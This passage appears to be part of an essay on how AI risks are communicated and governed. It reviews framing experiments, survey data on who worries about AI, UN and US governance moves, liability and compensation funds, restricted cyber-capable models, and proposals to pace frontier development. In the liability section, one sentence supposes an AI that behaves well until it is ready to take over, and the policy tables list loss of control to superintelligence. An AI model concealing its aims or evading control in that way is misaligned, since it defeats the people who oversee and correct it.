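A bigger experiment, Harell and Lieberman's *How information about race-based health disparities affects policy preferences* (2021), found the same split. It told some participants about the racial gap in death rates. According to MIT's *Study reveals mixed reactions about Covid-19 health disparities*, the sample was 3,961 American adults, who had also rated how warmly they felt towards other racial groups. White people with warm feelings towards Black people became more supportive of a strong public health response, while those with colder feelings became less supportive and saw less risk. The researchers summed up the second reaction as "this is their problem, not ours" in Public Health Post's *Communicating Covid-19 Racial Disparities*.

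Black participants who hadn't known about the gap came to see the disease as a greater risk. Before the pandemic, Dunham, Lieberman and Snell's *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?* (2016) reported some evidence of the same response in an experiment on how people react to racial differences in disease. This is a strong reason to tell people about unequal risk, since those in most danger can't take extra care if they don't know about it.

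### How far to trust the backlash

Two later studies found no backlash, though neither repeats the earlier experiments closely enough to count as a failed replication. Fox, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?*, gave 1,353 New York State residents one of two articles about who should get the first vaccines. One blamed racism for COVID-19's unequal toll and said minorities should be a focus of vaccine outreach. It had no effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated, in any racial or political group. But only 14% of the sample had voted for Donald Trump, and a person who cares little about other people's risk may still want a vaccine.

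*Black Americans Are More Concerned and More Willing to Take Action*, in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, describes the second study, a pair of experiments in 2023 and 2024 with about 9,500 adults. White participants didn't react badly to a message explaining the structural causes of the racial gap. However, all participants read about the gap, with or without its causes, so the result can't show what happens when people first hear about it. It also doesn't contradict the findings of Skinner-Dorkenoo's group, because the difference in results between their second and third articles was small enough to be due to chance.

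In a neighbouring field, the political scientists Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz reported in 2007 that White Americans became more supportive of the death penalty when told that it was unfair because most of the people executed were Black. Ryden Butler and colleagues repeated the test in 2018 and found no such increase. That is a good reason to be careful with any striking result of this kind from a single survey.

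The wider evidence still points to some risk. *How journalists frame racial disparities in health can matter* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) describes a review of 17 health news experiments, on topics from melanoma to heart disease. The review concluded that contrasting one group with another can mislead and polarise people. I think the average effect is small or absent but can be large among people who already dislike the group in question.

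Timing seems to matter too. In *Race, redistribution, and partisanship*, Ali, Beramendi and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on the same panel of Americans. In October 2020, reminding people that COVID-19 had hit Black and Hispanic communities hardest lowered support for redistributive policies, mostly among Republicans. By March 2021, a stronger reminder no longer affected Republicans, though it lowered support for taxes on income and wealth among other people. They argue that a cue changes minds only while people are unsure how to read a policy or where their party stands on it. By March, Republicans had firmly opposed the new Democratic president's relief programme, so they learned nothing new from the reminder.

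If that is right, how AI risk is described may matter most before the parties have settled their positions. But the COVID-19 experiments were about race in one country, and warnings about AI more often single out the poor, or poorer countries. Skinner-Dorkenoo's group cite a study of Dutch Twitter posts about Ebola, which found that posts about cases in North America expressed fear more often than posts about West Africa. That suggests distance between countries can have a similar effect, though Dutch people may also have had more reason to expect contact with travelers from North America.

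### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics such as Gebru and Whittaker worry about the opposite problem, that warnings of a danger to everyone draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present harms such as bias, and some about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi reported their conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

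Participants were much more worried about present harms than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. With so many participants, a large drop in that concern would have been hard to miss.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last. It is weaker evidence against many critics' fear that one problem will draw funding away from the other. A person can consider both problems extremely serious, but a foundation that gives more of its budget to one has less left for the other. The experiments also measured attitudes soon after people had read a few headlines, and extinction had been in the news since 2023. They could therefore detect the effect of a little more coverage, but not what public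 opinion would have been without any.

They also don't cover the people who write laws and award grants. A minister has limited time, and may spend it on a summit about superintelligence instead of a bill about automated benefit decisions. Some laws on present harms have passed anyway. In May 2025, two years after the extinction statement, the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. But one law can't show what else might have passed if politicians had heard less about extinction. To find out, researchers would have to track budgets and parliamentary time over several years, and compare places where talk of extinction spread early with places where it spread late.

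Warnings can also have little effect. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave about 2,400 Americans expert forecasts that AI would make its major breakthroughs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and compared them with people who read no forecast. The forecasts shifted when people expected AI to replace workers, but barely changed how much they worried about their own jobs or whether they wanted the government to do more about it. So telling people that a danger is close may not be enough to make them want action, even when it could affect them personally.

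Neither study tested the dilemma directly. To do so, researchers would describe the same AI disaster, such as an attack on the power grid, to all participants and vary only whether they said it would hurt all of us, hurt the poor, or reach everyone and hurt the poor most. They would also have to ask participants to divide a budget, since ratings alone don't show what people would give up.

### Who worries about AI

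In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported on a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated dangers such as nuclear waste and air pollution. White men saw less risk than White women or people of other races. Researchers call this the white male effect, although about 30% of the White men accounted for most of it. These men had more education and higher incomes than the rest, were more conservative, and trusted the authorities more.

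One explanation is that people with power, who run institutions and profit from them, have more control over the risks and more reason to think them acceptable. Another, which Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed in 2007, is that people play down dangers when admitting them would threaten a way of life they value. A man who believes in free enterprise and respects hierarchy may hear a warning about industry as an attack on people like himself. A study by Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid (2011) gives some support to the explanation based on power. In Sweden, where the sexes are more equal than in most countries, men and women saw about the same amount of risk, while people with foreign backgrounds saw more than native Swedes did.

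Men are more optimistic about AI than women. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 22% of American men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Among AI experts, 63% of men and 36% of women did. The gap is wider among experts, so a lack of knowledge about AI can't easily explain it.

Income showed a similar pattern in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. Support for developing AI was 59% among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 33% among those below $30,000. Opposing AI isn't quite the same as fearing it, and the survey took place long before most people had used a chatbot.

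Ethnic differences in concern about AI depend on what the AI is used for. In a UK survey for a 2025 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, 39% of people were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. That extra concern looks well founded, given how many of the known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in America were of Black people. Researchers could easily miss it if they asked only about AI in general.

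The pattern partly reverses between countries. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of respondents in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned, but only 16% of those in South Korea were. For a report the same year, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed people in 47 countries and found that 57% in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

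Powerlessness doesn't always make people more fearful, since people in poorer countries were less worried than those in richer ones. They may expect more from AI, as Bostrom thinks they should, or they may have heard less about it. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than their neighbours. People in rich countries could also be right to worry more, since AI can so far do more of the jobs there. South Korea shows that wealth alone doesn't explain how worried people are either.

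The white male effect holds partly for AI, in some countries and most clearly as a difference between men and women. It suggests that powerful men would play down AI's dangers, including extinction, whereas Gebru remarked that billionaires dwell on extinction because they can't imagine anything else attacking them. Both could be true of different people. The surveys here asked about AI in general, so they don't show who fears extinction in particular.

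### What an accurate warning would include

Much of the dilemma comes from treating "AI risk" as one thing. A warning can accurately describe both the shared danger and the inequality if it specifies the event, who would be hit first, and whether anyone would escape.

| Vague warning | More accurate warning |
| --- | --- |
| A cyberattack would hurt us all. | If an attack cut off the power for weeks, nearly everyone in the city would lose it. Families without savings or stored food would be in danger first. |
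| AI-made viruses threaten the poor. | An engineered virus could kill people in any country. It would probably spread fastest in crowded homes, and rich people might not be able to isolate for long enough. |
| AI will take everyone's job. | Office workers in rich countries are losing work first. People without savings or unemployment benefits will find it hardest to recover. |
| AI could kill the most vulnerable. | If people lost control of an AI far more capable than they are, money would probably protect nobody. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. |

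The first two warnings resemble what Wicke, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a targeted universalist message in *Testing message strategies that minimize White Americans’ backlash to racial equity information*. Such a message describes a policy as good for everyone and adds which groups it would help most. A warning in this form gives well-off people a reason to act without telling them that the risk is the same for everyone.

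It also helps to tell people their own risk as well as how it compares with others'. "Poor people are three times as likely to die" is true if 3% of the poor and 1% of the rich would die, and also if 90% and 30% would. A rich person who hears only the ratio may feel safe in both cases, but would be badly wrong in the second. In the COVID-19 experiments, telling people that most of the dead were White might have weakened the false comfort, but the researchers didn't test this.

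Describing circumstances instead of groups could also help. "People who can't work from home" includes both a White bus driver and a Black nurse, and both can see from it why they are in danger. But never naming the group would hide discrimination where it is the cause, as it may be when police misidentify Black suspects. Explaining causes didn't prevent the backlash in Skinner-Dorkenoo's experiment, so more careful wording is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

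Some harms will never reach the people whose support is needed. An executive in Zurich has little to fear from a faulty system that screens asylum claims. Telling the executive otherwise might win a signature, but it would be false, and people who discover that a warning was exaggerated may not believe the next one. The honest appeal here is to fairness. Harell and Lieberman's results suggest that this can work, since White people who felt warmly towards Black people wanted a stronger response once they knew who was dying.

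## Who decides, who pays and who is protected

Voters who take a warning about AI seriously still have to decide what to ask the government for, and their choice depends on whom they expect AI to harm.

If one uncontrolled system could kill people everywhere, limits on dangerous development work only if they cover every country able to build such a system. People who hold the universal view therefore want limits that broad, and a way to check that rivals obey them. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so few governments would have to agree at first, and these two could decide the response to a danger that threatens every country.

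People who hold the concentration view mostly want rights, representation and redress. They want people to be able to find out when software has rejected their claim, appeal to a human and get compensation. They also want the people affected to help write the rules. On the conditional view, each danger needs its own response.

| Danger | Main tool | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions about benefits or asylum | Explanation, appeal, compensation | Each national government |
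| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Early access for defenders, money for repairs | AI companies, software makers, lenders |
| Engineered pathogen | Screening of DNA orders, vaccine factories | Nearly every country |
| Gradual disempowerment | Taxes on AI profits or shared ownership | National governments, before workers lose their bargaining power |
| Seizure of power | Courts, divided control of military AI | Institutions that can restrain their own leaders |
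| Loss of control to a superintelligence | Limits on training, with inspections | Every country able to build one |

Some of these tools conflict. A government that can stop a company from training a dangerous system can also use that power against a company it dislikes.

### The UN panel, Geneva and New Delhi

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. According to Inter Press Service's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. In August 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which include these countries.

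The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may not cover military AI. It has no power to inspect laboratories or demand data from companies.

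The United States still objected and insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members in February 2026. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, wanted international frameworks that would guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping the rules.

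The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also declined to recommend policies. Bengio said that doing so would politicise the work. A government that can't afford its own experts now benefits from the panel's free assessment. But many developing countries still depend on AI systems they cannot inspect or audit, as Dickinson points out in *AI explained*, and an annual report doesn't change that.

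The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs found growing but non-binding agreement on four points, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise needs weighing against its risks, gaps in computing power and skills need investment, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone.

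*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the meeting's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building up countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The two goals overlap, because a country that can test a model is better placed both to use it and to refuse it. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research group, told the meeting that oversight capacity was one of the least-discussed divides (ITU, *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*).

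The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI, but Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) lists how to finance and run it among the open questions. The panel relies on donors, including Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation.

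India had hosted its own summit in February 2026. The United States and China were among the 86 countries that endorsed its declaration, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Leading AI companies voluntarily promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. If they keep the second promise, it could help speakers of languages such as Tigrinya.

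India did much better. Its IT minister announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China*. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains. India can bargain for such things because it has a huge market and many engineers. Countries like Chad can't, and the year's meetings gave them a chance to be heard and a shared set of facts, but no right to early warning, no guaranteed access to models and no say over their release.

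### Decisions in Washington

The American government and a few companies decided among themselves whether and when the most advanced AI models would be available. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it widely.

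The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law authorizing it. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic's model may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that nobody outside the government can check whether the action was legitimate. The government finished the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it.

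The secrecy also creates a problem for other countries. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A health ministry in Nairobi, for example, can't plan around a rule it isn't allowed to read. Even American allies were uneasy. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American models.

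The AI companies have much better access to governments than most countries do. In June, France invited the heads of several of them to lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part in the summit as partners, but most of the world's governments weren't there.

### Making the companies pay

Liability law could give AI companies a financial reason to be careful. Under negligence rules, a victim has to prove that the company was careless, which is hard when the evidence is inside the company's software. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the product was defective or, under the strictest rules, that it caused the harm.

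The European Union's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss alone. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system could therefore claim under the rules, while a family whose benefits an automated system wrongly stopped could not. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed law meant to make AI claims easier to prove.

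Liability also tends to protect poor people less. Courts often base compensation on lost earnings, so a company that causes a death may owe $3 million if the victim would have earned $100,000 a year for 30 years, but $30,000 if the victim would have earned $1,000 a year. Victims abroad may also not be able to sue in the company's home country. In 1986, an American judge sent the Bhopal victims' claims to India. Union Carbide settled three years later for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the more than 500,000 people whose claims officials accepted.

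A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it bears only part of the damage from a very large disaster. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk, even though the total expected damage is twenty times as large.

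Compulsory insurance narrows the gap, because an insurer will inspect the company and charge more for reckless behaviour. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site and share larger losses among themselves, up to a total of about $16 billion. Yet the Fukushima accident in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. AI would be even harder to insure, because insurers set prices from past claims, of which there are few, and a fault in a widely used model could bring thousands of claims at once. Some American insurers have already tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

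The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge companies for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage, and a court decides that one in 1,000 such accidents would have caused $1 trillion. The court could then add $1 billion to the damages, which the company would have to pay while it still existed. However, the court would have to guess the odds, and a system that behaved well until it was ready to take over would produce no near misses to charge for.

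### The loss and damage fund

When harm crosses borders and no company can pay for it, victims have to rely on other governments. Climate change is the closest precedent. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on behalf of small island states, that industrial countries pay into an insurance pool for losses from rising seas. Governments did not agree to create a fund for loss and damage until 2022, and the first pledges came a year later.

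| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| American pledge | $17.5 million |
| First round of grants, opened in late 2025 | $250 million |
| All pledges by late 2025 | about $800 million |
| Damage and losses from Pakistan's 2022 floods | over $30 billion |
| Estimated yearly loss in developing countries by 2030 | $290–580 billion |

All the pledges together would cover about one day of need at the lower estimate. Countries had paid in only about half of what they had pledged by then, and the United States had left the fund's board. The estimates are rough because they depend on how much the world warms and how well countries adapt, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

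Contributions to the fund are voluntary because rich countries insisted that it imply no legal liability. For oil spills, payments are compulsory. Tanker owners must carry insurance, and when a spill costs more than the policy covers, an international fund pays additional compensation, up to a limit. Companies that receive oil by sea in member countries must contribute to that fund according to how much they receive. An AI fund could likewise charge companies according to the computing power they use, so that it wouldn't depend on governments' generosity after a disaster.

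Deciding who should pay into such a fund would be easier than it is for the climate fund, because a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, while millions of polluters caused global warming over two centuries. Even so, it might be impossible to tell which model a criminal had used.

Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so a fund would have to pay everyone in advance. At Jones's figure of $100,000 a person for a 1% risk of death, paying 8 billion people would cost $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. A company could impose this risk without being able to pay even a small fraction of that sum, which is a strong reason to prevent such risks rather than price them.

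### Early access to AI that finds software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company thought it too dangerous to release publicly and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the first group as 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 others that Anthropic did not name. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access. OpenAI soon offered its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the European Commission and to verified security specialists.

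In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including hospitals and suppliers of power and water (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, named 14 of the countries. India was the only developing country among them, and none was in Africa or Latin America. About 200 organisations had such tools, though Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need them.

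Anthropic had a reasonable defence of its choices. It picked organisations whose software many others use, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. When a partner repairs an operating system, a clinic in Malawi that runs it can install the repair free of charge.

But a repair can increase the danger to people who are slow to install it, because criminals can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Suppose this takes them five days. A bank that updates its computers within two days is safe, while a clinic that takes 60 days is exposed for 55. In 2017 a malicious program disrupted hospitals across England by using a flaw that Microsoft had repaired about two months earlier. Software that only a few local banks use may get no repair, because nobody with access to the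 model has looked at it.

The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) warns that developing economies may be disproportionately exposed, because attackers look for weak defences. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva pointed out that repairs cost money, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. The warning is a forecast, and nobody has yet shown that attackers hit excluded countries harder in 2026. The exclusion may also be brief, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Defenders in poor countries would then get the tools at the same time as their attackers.

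Chatham House recommends that countries without models like Mythos work together by sharing warnings and forming teams that can help across borders. This would be cheaper than building a rival to Mythos, but it still wouldn't give them early warning, which Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) treats as central to the problem. A company could fix part of this at little cost by giving one response team from each region early access and paying for its work.

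### Vulnerable people under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention poverty as a reason for protection. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A lender might break this rule by using AI to find people desperate for cash and then pressing ruinous loans on them. The act also bans some kinds of social scoring, in which an organisation treats people badly because of how they behaved in an unrelated setting.

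Most of the harms that critics of AI describe fall under a different part of the act, on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets benefits, a job, a loan or asylum. Their makers will have to check the data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. A public body will have to consider which groups a system could harm before using it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Tanner and colleagues report that the EU postponed them to December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use can have until August 2030 to comply.

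Since August 2025, by contrast, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce dangers such as help with weapons and loss of control. Apart from the bans, the EU started regulating risks to everyone more than two years before it will start regulating the systems that judge welfare claimants. Critics who fear that catastrophe gets priority over present harm have a better example in this timing than in any survey of public opinion. But the reason may be more mundane, since the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and companies had lobbied for more time.

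The EU's AI Act protects people less at the border than at work. It bans systems that read emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety, but lets border authorities use them under its rules for high-risk systems. It also doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems that they can't sell in the EU.

### Slowing down, and who stays ahead

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

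In November Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. It does come from the head of a company that already leads the field. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue can easily pay, but a start-up with $10 million can't. The usual reply is to apply the rules only to the most capable models. Training one costs far more than testing it, so a company that can't afford the test probably couldn't have built the model.

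A mandatory wait would not necessarily entrench the leading company. If a company six months ahead of its rival has to wait three months, its lead shrinks to three months. The lead returns to six months when the rival reaches the same level and has to wait three months too. A licence would be different if the government could refuse it indefinitely, because the rival might never catch up.

Countries, like companies, could be left behind. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons recognised five nuclear powers, while other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. The five still have their weapons. A country without a frontier AI laboratory could reasonably fear a similar bargain over AI. Limits on freely downloadable models would hurt such countries most, because those are often the only capable models their companies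 can afford or adapt.

Yet unrestricted development doesn't help such countries catch up either. Bengio told reporters in July that a plateau in AI's capabilities would give other countries more time to catch up, while continued exponential growth would widen the gaps. A deliberate slowdown could have the same effect as the natural plateau he described, provided that the leaders shared models and training during it. If they didn't share either, the other countries would wait longer for new medicines without catching up.

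Some also object that officials could abuse the power to block a model. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power" for later administrations. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party early access to a new model before an election. It wants Congress to write the rules, with public disclosure and a right to challenge decisions in court. Those safeguards would protect American companies and voters better than people abroad, who can't vote for Congress. Governments of countries without AI labs could at least ask to choose some of the evaluators Amodei wants inside the companies, and to receive the evaluators' warnings at the same time as Washington.
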